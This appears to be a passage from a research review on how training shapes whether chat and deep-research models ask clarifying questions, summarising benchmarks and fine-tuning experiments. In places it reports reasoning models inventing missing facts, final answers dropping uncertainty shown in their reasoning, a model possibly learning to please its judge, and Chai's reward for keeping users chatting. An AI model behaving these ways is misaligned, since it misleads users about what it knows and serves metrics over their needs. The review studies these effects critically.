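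Of the original three steps, OpenAI's current help page confirms only that ChatGPT may ask questions before it does the research. A separate model may still write the questions, and another step may still turn the user's replies into a detailed prompt. The editable plan may now do part of that work, since it gives the research model a fuller description of the task that the user can correct first.

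OpenAI's statement that the research model will not ask for more context applies to o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, and it may not hold for the models that replaced them in ChatGPT. A newer research model might ask the questions itself, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did in Wen and colleagues' tests without being told to look for gaps.

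## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also make a model ask more or fewer follow-up questions. Researchers mostly test this on open models, because versions from before and after a stage of training are available.

### Counting questions against human speakers

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages as clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", or none of these. A follow-up question here asks the person to say more about something they have mentioned,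 unlike a follow-up offer.

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts than the messages people wrote. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in 3% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 0%, while people asked a follow-up question in 28% and GPT-3.5 in 11%. In the English lessons, however, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did, so the gap depends heavily on the kind of conversation.

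Because a model could ask as often as a person but at the wrong moments, Shaikh and colleagues also measured how well the model's questions coincided with the human ones. They used Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5's clarifying questions averaged 0.2. When two therapists or counsellors independently wrote the next message, their clarifying questions scored 48 for agreement with each other, though that figure is based on only four clarifying questions.

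To look for a cause, the researchers ran the emotional support test on Llama 7B models from successive stages of training. Two had preference tuning on human feedback, one with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the model directly on pairs of responses, and the other with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains it on a reward model's scores.

| Who wrote the messages | Follow-up questions (% of turns) | Clarifying questions (% of turns) | Agreement on when to clarify |
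|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 3.05 | 48.5 |
| Llama 7B, base | 15.6 | 3.01 | 14.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 | 2.24 | 14.4 |
| Then DPO | 11.2 | 2.11 | 5.2 |
| Then PPO | 12.1 | 2.58 | 6.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the rate of follow-up questions, and preference tuning reduced it by three to four percentage points. The effect on clarifying questions is much less clear, since DPO lowered their rate slightly and PPO raised it. The test had about 1,100 supporter turns, so the difference between the lowest rate (2.1%) and the highest (3.0%) is about ten questions. Preference tuning had a sharper effect on where the models asked clarifying questions (last column). They asked about as many as before, but at points where a human supporter was less likely to ask one.

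Shaikh and colleagues got similar results when they trained Mistral 7B themselves and tested ten versions from each stage. Agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning and fell as DPO went on. Follow-up questions dropped from 20% to 16% of turns, while clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Their conclusion that preference tuning erodes this behaviour holds for follow-up questions and for timing, but not for the number of clarifying questions.

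The data Shaikh and colleagues used for DPO suggest a reason. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Preference tuning can turn a modest majority in the data into a strong habit, so an imbalance of this size could matter. But the count included every kind of question, including closing offers, and they did not correct the imbalance and retrain to see whether the effect disappeared.

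The base model's near-perfect match with the human rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was continuing a transcript in which a supporter was asking questions. Fine-tuning gives the model a different role and format as well as any new tendency to ask, and researchers cannot easily hold the format constant. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format, so the comparison used plain prompts for the base version and chat prompts for the tuned one. The paper suggests that a fairer test would show the base model several examples in a matching format.

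Comparisons between finished commercial models are even harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-instruct, an OpenAI model trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29% of the emotional support turns, compared with 12% for GPT-4. More preference tuning could explain GPT-4's lower rate, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Clarification in real chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, applied similar labels to logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They report that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in this comparison were the assistants' users, who clarified in 6% of turns, compared with 2% for the assistants. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns.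 These figures are not evidence that chat assistants clarify less often than people in the same role.

The chat assistants may still have needed to ask more often. Their users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ, although the tasks differed and users also make corrections after clear requests. Instead of asking, the assistants tended to give more than the user had reasonably asked for. They did this in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. The researchers did not have Bing Chat's system prompts, so they could not tell from the logs which behavior was the model's habit and which came from its instructions.

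Shaikh and colleagues built a test called RIFTS from the ChatGPT logs. They trained a forecaster to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next message would correct a misunderstanding, seek clarification, ask for more, or do none of these. A model should respond with a clarifying question in the first two cases and a follow-up question in the third. For the test, they selected 1,740 messages for which the forecast was correct and confident. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, correctly asked nothing in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but asked as expected in only 2% of the other cases.

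The 2% figure overstates the failure. The messages that are supposed to prompt a clarifying question include "What causes tailbone pain?", but many users would be happy with a list of common causes.

### Reasoning training and withheld answers

A user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. An assistant could ask for the weight, say that it cannot tell, or answer with a clear caveat. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts all three as *abstaining*, or refraining from a definite answer. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that call for abstaining, from 20 datasets.

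Abstaining and asking are related, but an assistant can do one without the other. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the assistant should abstain, but no reply from the user would help. An assistant can also give a full answer and then ask whether it understood correctly, which is not abstaining. Abstention covers asking, hedging and admitting ignorance together, so when it falls, asking alone might have fallen more, less or not at all.

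Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics, their speciality. The researchers had deleted everything before the final question of some problems, and the models often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but it abstained as often as before or less.

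The reasoning text often expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out. This resembles the gap Su and Cardie found and fits the prediction that rewarding task outcomes encourages guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each training stage. On most kinds of question, the model abstained more often after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and less often after the later reinforcement learning on checkable results. But on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, which are the closest to an underspecified request, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the training conversations contained too few such questions. Each stage introduced new data as well as a new method,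 so comparing the versions doesn't show whether the data or the method caused a change. Tülu's training data also included examples resembling one of the test sets, which may explain some of the increase in abstention on other kinds of question.

### Whether models can identify what is missing

A model might fail to ask because it cannot tell what it needs to know. *QuestBench* (2025) tests this by giving models logic, planning and mathematics problems that lack a necessary fact and having them choose the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91 to 98% of the grade-school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. GPT-4o did about as well in mathematics, but scored 27% in logic and 24% in planning. These models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The difference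 between subjects is more informative, because it suggests that finding what is missing from a hard problem can be a large part of solving it.

QuestBench has models choose from a fixed set of questions, so it measures ability rather than habit. Other benchmarks require more than choosing a question. In *MIRA-Math* (2026), the model must write its own request precisely enough that a second model, which holds the missing information, accepts it. AR-Bench, introduced in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), requires models to gather evidence through a series of questions. *UserBench* (2025) simulates a person planning a trip who reveals preferences gradually and indirectly. Models used tools well but struggled to uncover what the user wanted.

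Researchers can also look for signs of ambiguity in a model's internal activations. *FinInteract* (2026) did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations. In two open Qwen models, the probes identified what type of ambiguity a financial question contained. They also did so in base versions, so this information did not have to come from fine-tuning. However, the probes may have relied on the wording of the questions, and *FinInteract* lists a control for wording among the checks still needed.

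*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) makes a stronger claim, as its title indicates. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Both results fit the idea that models can detect a problem with a question without having the habit of acting on it, though a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can read.

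Retrieved passages can also weaken the habit. Su and Cardie found that these passages made models' answers more accurate but made the models even less likely to act on an ambiguity they could recognise. If newer models behave the same way, that is another reason for a deep research product to ask its questions before it searches.

### Whether a prompt is enough

Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions made it ask more often but did not teach it when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues told the model to ask clarifying and follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations, but not to overuse them. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its turns, compared with 28% for humans. Clarifying questions rose from 0 to 1.2%, but they coincided with the human ones slightly less often than chance would predict.

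In the later work on chat logs, Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction to ask a question whenever their forecaster predicted that the user would need to clarify, correct or follow up, and left it out otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% on RIFTS with this method, while the seven models without it averaged 23%. So even a small model could produce the right kind of response when the forecaster decided the timing. The score probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a similar forecaster had selected the test messages. On a wider sample, the forecaster scored 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

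Abstention responded better to instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should abstain. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, without a significant loss of precision. Abstaining is easier than asking a good question, though, because the model does not have to work out which detail would help.

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) shows this difficulty in games where one player identifies the object another player describes. Qwen-72B asked for clarification on 24% of items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and answers from people did not improve its performance. GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of items and Qwen-7B on fewer than 0.1%.

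### How often newer models ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions, and ran 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates are not comparable with the 5% Su and Cardie found in older models, because the tool is a hint that asking is allowed. But all three models had the same tool, so differences in how their developers trained them are a likely explanation for the gap between them. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, when a wrong assumption could already have wasted much of the work.

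Asking more often is not always better. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and used a language model to judge the questions that other models asked. Among runs that contained questions, it judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, in 31% of theirs. Across all models, it judged that they asked too little in 26% of runs with questions, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused failures, but harder tasks could also explain both.

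Models also differ in whether they benefit from the user's reply. On *FinInteract*'s ambiguous financial questions, GPT-5's score rose from 6.4 to 20.2 when it could ask the user as well as search. GPT-4o's fell from 12.1 to 4.6, and two open Qwen models also did worse. These three models would not have improved by learning to ask more often unless they also learned to use the answers.

Some of the newest models can ask questions that closely match what a task leaves out. *AM-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which a model it calls GPT-Sol was given a bank-transaction task with missing details. The model asked which company to look for, where to write the output and what format to use. When given the full instructions, it completed the task without asking anything. The paper presents these single runs as examples, so they show that the model can do this but not how often it does.

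### Ambiguity by design

Most of these tests use requests that researchers selected or altered so that a question would be appropriate. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 310 student-written tasks in which one speaker is deliberately vague, and the assistant fails if it guesses, even when the guess is right. People succeeded 85% of the time, compared with about 60% for Llama 3.1 405B and 51% for GPT-4o. The test is a fair measure of whether a model can gather missing details, but it does not show how often a model should ask in ordinary use, where some guesses are safe.

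Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, deal with part of this problem by charging for questions. Their score for a conversation is

$$R = U - C - P,$$

where $U$ is 1 if the assistant identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise, $C$ is a cost for the length of the assistant's messages, and $P$ is a penalty for events such as irrelevant questions or further questions after the meaning is clear. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in efficiency and in when they stopped asking, which a simple success rate would have hidden.

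Even so, they kept only requests that were visibly ambiguous, had no dominant interpretation, and would get a different answer once clarified. They also treated every interpretation as equally likely, though in everyday chat one interpretation may be right nine times out of ten.

Gan and colleagues give an example of this. "Tell me about the source of the Nile" could refer to the river or to a board game called *Source of the Nile*. ChatGPT described the river without asking, and a user who meant the game could say so in one more sentence.

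## Experiments that train chat models to ask

Researchers isolate the effect of a reward by training copies of one model with different rewards and counting the questions each copy then asks. Most have used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

### Judging a question by where it leads

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed that instead of giving single-turn labels, annotators reply to each clarifying question, read the model's next answer, and then choose between responses. They tested this with simulated annotators on two collections of factual questions. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, each with answers from up to five annotators. AmbigQA adds answers to other readings of the same questions. For each distinct answer, the researchers simulated one user who expected it.

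The labelling uses four fine-tuned models. One writes six clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer. A third plays each user in turn, replying to every clarifying question as someone who expects that user's answer would. The fourth reads the reply and answers. A clarifying question $q$ then scores the share of the $k$ users who end up with the answer they expected:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

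Here $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer the model gives after that user's reply, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The direct answer's score is the share of users whose expected answer it matches. In each training pair, the higher-scoring response is preferred, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie.

One of their examples is "Who is the highest paid football player?". In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, who play soccer, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Suppose one user expects Ronaldo, another expects Burrow, and the model's direct answer is Ronaldo. That answer satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. If the model instead asks "Soccer or American football?", each user's reply leads it to the answer that user expects, and the question scores 1. If it asks "Salary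 or total earnings?", both users might reply "salary". The model still can't tell them apart, so it gives both of them Ronaldo and the question scores 0.5. This tie goes to the direct answer, so the training pairs rank the useful question first, the direct answer second and the useless question last.

The label also depends on how well the model uses the reply. If it asks about the sport but then names the wrong quarterback, the question scores only 0.5 and loses the tiebreak.

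An annotator who had soccer in mind and saw only the first response would probably have preferred "Ronaldo" to either question, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example. Averaging the outcomes also avoids the earlier problem with majority votes. But the average weights every reading equally, so the label would still favour asking even if 95 of 100 people who ask about football players meant soccer and the question helped only the other five.

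### How much the labels changed

Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on such pairs with DPO and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The table shows each model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of expected answers the model gave with the share of its answers that were expected. For versions that could choose between asking and answering, the table also shows how often they asked.

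| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then preferences by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can choose, supervised fine-tuning only | 21.3 (asks 12%) | 28.2 (asks 40%) | 20.3 (asks 43%) |
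| Can choose, then preferences by outcome | 24.3 (asks 56%) | 29.1 (asks 57%) | 24.6 (asks 61%) |

The last two rows are direct evidence that a fine-tuning objective can create the habit. Llama 2 responded to about 12% of the questions with a follow-up question, and to about 56% when only the preference training changed.

The experiment does not test Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why commercial models seldom ask, which is that judgements of single responses suppress asking. They used a reward model trained on such judgements only to rank clarifying questions against each other, in versions that always asked. To test the explanation, they would have had to apply those judgements to the versions that could choose whether to ask.

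These versions also learned very little about which requests were ambiguous. Llama 2's choice between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. Llama 3 and Gemma did about as poorly. A separate classifier, trained only to predict the labels, reached 59.0%. Llama 2 did better on a second measure, scoring 61.9% compared with 55.4% for chance. This measure counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question is unambiguous and the model's answer is correct. Llama 2 may therefore have learned to ask when its own answer was likely to be wrong, whether or not the request was ambiguous.

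The simulated users may have rewarded this. When Llama 2 always asked, training on outcomes raised its score by 6.6 points on ambiguous questions and by 7.3 points on unambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Their examples suggest another explanation, that the simulated user knew the answer and hinted at it. When asked who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the model asked which individual or organisation had won. The simulated user replied "The individuals who won", in the plural, and the model then named both winners instead of one. In another case, the model offered two release years for a film and the simulated user picked the correct one, which a real person who wanted to know the release date could not have done.

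As precautions, the researchers tested with a different simulator from the one they had used in training and discarded replies that contained the expected answer. But both simulators had been given that answer, so their replies could still hint at it. The study had no human users, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with people who don't know the subject they are asking about.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

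Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the reward beyond a single reply. To score a response $m$, they let a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to two more turns, repeat this three times, and average the results:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{continuation})\right].$$

The score of a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

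$$R^*(t) = S(t) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1) + J(t).$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the text that the user has to read and write. $J$ is a language model's score, between 0 and 1, for qualities such as engagement.

The token penalty for short questions is very small. In the coding and mathematics tasks, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so a question and reply totaling 40 tokens reduce the reward by 0.02, while a 400-token program reduces it by 0.2. Writing a program based on a wrong guess, getting a correction and writing a second program therefore reduces the reward much more than asking first. But the reward includes no fixed penalty for interrupting the user.

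The judge may also have rewarded questions directly. The prompt that Wu and colleagues published for measuring interactivity reserves the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the judge in training used similar criteria, the model was rewarded for asking even when the user's reply changed nothing. Because the published prompt scores asking, a rise in measured interactivity also partly reflects more asking.

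In one coding example, the choice of reward changed which response scored higher. The simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote the function at once, adding steps nobody had asked for, such as removing common words, and its final program failed the tests. The trained version first asked about the tokenizer and error handling, and its program passed. When the researchers scored the two opening responses, a judge rated the program based on guesses higher for immediate helpfulness, but the questions received a much higher multi-turn reward.

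They also compared versions of the model trained on immediate rewards with versions trained on simulated continuations, using a document-writing task. The versions trained on continuations produced better documents, had shorter conversations and were more interactive. This comes closer to testing the single-turn explanation than anything in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the comparison doesn't include how often each version asked questions.

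In simulated tests, the trained model improved on the original in all three kinds of task. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. An untrained model prompted to ask questions scored in between, at 12.5% and 11.0%. Conversations also became shorter, falling from 3,400 to 2,370 tokens in mathematics.

These tests favored a model that asks questions. The simulated user in the writing task is instructed to save effort by making vague or incomplete requests at first, and to supply details when the assistant asks for them. A model trained with such users rarely receives a request that already includes everything it needs, so the training does little to teach it when not to ask.

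To measure the effect on complete requests, Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages in which annotators marked each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. They tested the version of the model trained on coding, without training it further. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on about 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%. The trained model asks less often when a question is unambiguous, but training increased both rates by similar factors.

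In everyday use, most of the trained model's questions could still be unnecessary. Li and colleagues report that 22% of the questions in Abg-CoQA are ambiguous. If the same share of everyday requests were ambiguous, the model would ask roughly 33 questions in every 100 conversations, and about 22 of them would be about requests that were already clear.

### The test with real users

Wu and colleagues also tested the trained model with 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model, without knowing which. The workers first gave brief answers to questions about their topic, so that they started with a rough idea, and then exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant.

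Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and 57% of its users rated their document as very good, compared with 39% for the original. They also finished 10.4% sooner than users of the original and 15.6% sooner than users of the prompted version, so the prompt alone made people about 6% slower. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

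The gains therefore do not depend entirely on the simulator. But the study's conditions favoured questions. A personal statement depends on facts that only its writer knows and on the writer's tastes. The eight-turn minimum also prevented participants from leaving after one request, as someone looking up a quick fact might. Participants received $10 for a conversation that lasted 28 minutes on average, so they had less reason to mind the time.

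The study also doesn't show that questions alone caused the improvement. The training changed how the model made suggestions and how much it wrote, and participants praised the model for helping them focus on one part of a story at a time. Some still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Rewards for asking at the right moment

Several other methods differ mainly in which questions they reward. STaR-GATE, which Andukuri and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates users with different personas and open-ended tasks, then fine-tunes the model on the conversations in which its questions led to a good outcome. According to Zhang and colleagues, STaR-GATE scores a question by how likely the right answer becomes after the user's reply. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar score on their own clarifying questions. Llama 2 reached an F1 of 27.2 when they ranked questions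 by that score, and 32.8 when they instead checked whether the final answer was correct. For Llama 3, the two results were almost equal.

Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, by Chen and colleagues, trains a model to choose between asking and answering. Each training pair contains one response that asks and one that answers, and the response with the better action for that request is marked as preferred. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, report that this method can outperform ordinary DPO on several conversational tasks. UserRL, by Qian and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations. Li and colleagues describe its reward as depending only on the outcome, so asking a question affects the reward only by changing how the conversation turns out.

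Li and colleagues' own experiment, from September 2026, separates these ingredients better than the other experiments do. They started with a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had supervised fine-tuning on conversations with clarifying questions, then trained copies of it with different combinations of rewards. Every copy earned a reward for a correct final answer. Some also earned a reward for how much the user's reply helped, using the log-probability measure described earlier. Others got an ambiguity bonus, which added 0.3 for asking about a request that annotators had marked as ambiguous, and subtracted 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. GPT-4o, which was given what the user wanted, wrote the user's replies.

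| Rewards in training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised start) | 0% | 0% | 58.1 |
| Correct answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| Correct answer and useful reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Correct answer and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

All five versions answered the same 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. They ranged from a model that never asks to one that asks about almost every ambiguous request. Since they share a starting point, the rewards are the most likely cause of the differences, although Li and colleagues ran each combination only once.

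The result in the second row is surprising if the simple theory is right. The model trained only on final outcomes asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests, even though a simulated user was always available to reply. A likely reason is that it never asked questions at the start of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts, so it can't reward questions the model doesn't ask. The bonus overcame this because it penalised the model whenever it failed to ask about an ambiguous request. A model that rarely asks may therefore have had a suitable reward but asked too few questions during training to learn from them.

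The final version asks much more often when something is missing, but it still asks too many questions. Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so about six in ten of its questions concern requests that were already clear. Prompting did worse. When Li and colleagues let the original Qwen model choose between asking and answering, it asked a question in response to 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

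The final version asked 5.6% and 9.4% of the time on two collections of trivia and search questions that it had not seen in training. Li and colleagues take this to mean that it does not ask too much. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the AmbigQA annotators found about 56% of the questions in the second collection, NQ Open, ambiguous, so the model may have gone back to asking too little.

The ambiguity bonus helped prevent fake questions. Without it, roughly twice as many of the model's attempts to clarify failed, mostly because the model answered its own question or just restated the request. The researchers got similar results with a smaller, open simulator in place of GPT-4o, so the method does not depend on one simulated user. They did not test it with people, who may give vague or mistaken replies. The bonus also requires someone to label which requests are ambiguous. *CLAIM* (2026)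 describes a way to avoid such human labelling by building the training examples from measurements of uncertainty.

Another way to prevent excessive questions is to let the developer adjust the penalty for asking them, as Berant and colleagues did when they trained a version of Gemma 2 9B. In the figures that Li and colleagues quote, the model asked for clarification on 43% of ambiguous requests and 21% of clear ones.

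### Training that produces too many questions, or too few

Developers can teach a model to ask questions by training it only on incomplete requests and rewarding it for asking about what is missing. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from medical and mathematical problems and listed what was missing. Their model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that addressed nothing on the list. It gained 0.8 for asking about some of the missing details and 1 for asking about all of them at once. A single long list of questions therefore scores highest, with no deduction for how tedious it might be to answer.

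On incomplete problems, accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of answers the model gave after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. But on clearly specified tasks, the original Qwen2.5 7B always answered directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. A second version, which Zhao and colleagues trained to correct false claims in the user's request, answered directly 50% of the time. There may have been only eight clear tasks, since all the rates they report for them are multiples of one eighth, but a drop is what one would expect from this training.

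Redundant questions also increased. In 46% of test conversations, the version trained on false claims kept asking questions after it had dealt with every false claim, up from under 1% for the original model. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an efficiency issue that developers can tune.

Some of the improvement may not come from better questions. On ordinary medical exam questions with nothing missing, the trained model's accuracy rose from 65% to 94%, which asking can't explain. The second version went from 31% to 78% on graduate-level science questions outside its training subjects, an unusually large jump for a model of this size. The same language model simulated the user and judged the answers in both training and testing, so the trained model could have learned to produce answers that this particular judge rates highly. The researchers checked some of the final judgements with other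 models and found them stable, but they had no human users and acknowledge that they did not fully examine the judge for bias.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop asking questions too early. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares several methods on conversations where the model has to work out which thing a speaker means and may need to ask up to three questions. For each method, it reports how often the model answered correctly after asking exactly the right number of questions. When three were needed, the model did this in 48% of conversations with supervised fine-tuning, but in only 25% and 20% with two reinforcement learning methods. One model ended up answering after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three.

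### Chai's reward for engagement

All these rewards depend at least partly on whether the user gets what they wanted. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward that doesn't depend on that. The paper comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

The researchers trained a small model to predict from the conversation so far whether a reply would keep the user talking. The training labels came from real users' behavior. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Other versions required two or more further messages, or counted a reply as good if the user did not regenerate it. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement. The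 researchers did not change the chatbot itself, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels.

With 12 million training examples, selecting replies this way lengthened conversations by 51% compared with using no selection. Irvine and colleagues then tested each version on a separate group of new users for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
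|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continued conversation lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Selecting for replies that users were predicted to accept hardly changed the length but raised retention twice as much. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the two methods is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even for a company that wants users to return, longer conversations were a worse target than replies users were content with.

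Regenerated replies, the closest thing here to a measure of quality, fell by about the same amount under all three rewards, so rewarding continuation didn't make the replies worse by that measure. But these conversations were for entertainment, where continuing is much of the point, and nobody checked whether the replies were accurate or useful.

In an assistant that answers questions, the same labels would penalize good answers. If someone asks what a heart valve replacement is, understands the explanation and leaves, the final reply is labeled "not engaging". A reply that omits something and makes the user ask again gets the better label. Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to content. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

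This experiment supports the prediction that rewarding a chatbot for further messages produces more of them, and it does so with real users instead of simulated ones. It doesn't show that such a reward produces more questions, because Irvine and colleagues did not count them. The reward could easily have that effect even without any change to the chatbot, because the user sees only the draft that the reward model ranks highest out of four. If half of all drafts end in a question and the reward model always ranks those highest, the user will see a reply that ends in a question 94% of the time.

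## Experiments with questions in deep research

Researchers have run similar training experiments for deep research, where misreading a request matters more than in chat. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question the user before the research starts. They passed the clarified requests to research systems from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Tavily, and compared the reports with those the same systems wrote without clarifying questions.

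### How IntentRL turns grading criteria into questions

The training tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of 100 detailed research requests, each with a rubric for grading the report. Luo and colleagues trained on 50 and tested on the other 50. They had GPT-4.1 cut each request down to its core topic. One request was for the income and financial status of China's nine social strata, with a particular focus on the size and finances of the middle class. The short version mentioned only the "economic situation" of the nine strata. The details that GPT-4.1 removed became the user's hidden wishes. GPT-4.1 then reworded the rubric's criteria as further wishes, such as wanting the report to cover emerging trends.

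Next, Gemini 3 Pro arranged the wishes for each task in a graph of multiple-choice questions, where an answer can lead to new questions. In a task about several firms' involvement in AI, a user who says they care more about the firms' market activities is then asked about investments and products, while one who cares more about internal strategy is asked about strategic direction and staff development. Different answers produced 371 routes through the 50 graphs, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote these routes out as dialogues with 2,347 turns in total.

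The questioner is a version of Qwen2.5 7B. In the first stage of training, it reads part of a finished dialogue and writes several candidates for the next question. Training then makes the candidates that score above the group's average more likely. A model with only this training opened conversations well, but later drifted off topic and repeated questions even after the user objected. For the second stage, Luo and colleagues had this model talk to a user simulator, added those conversations to the original dialogues, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the mixture.

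With the settings they chose, the reward for a turn is

$$R = \begin{cases} 2s + f & \text{if } P = 0,\\ -2P + f & \text{if } P > 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity in meaning, measured by a text-embedding model, between the question and the closest hidden wish available in the graph at that point. The format score $f$ is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. $P$ is a penalty applied only in the second stage. A repeated question adds $2(n+1)$ to it, where $n$ is the number of earlier repetitions, and an irrelevant question adds the number of earlier irrelevant ones. There is also a penalty for merely restating the request.

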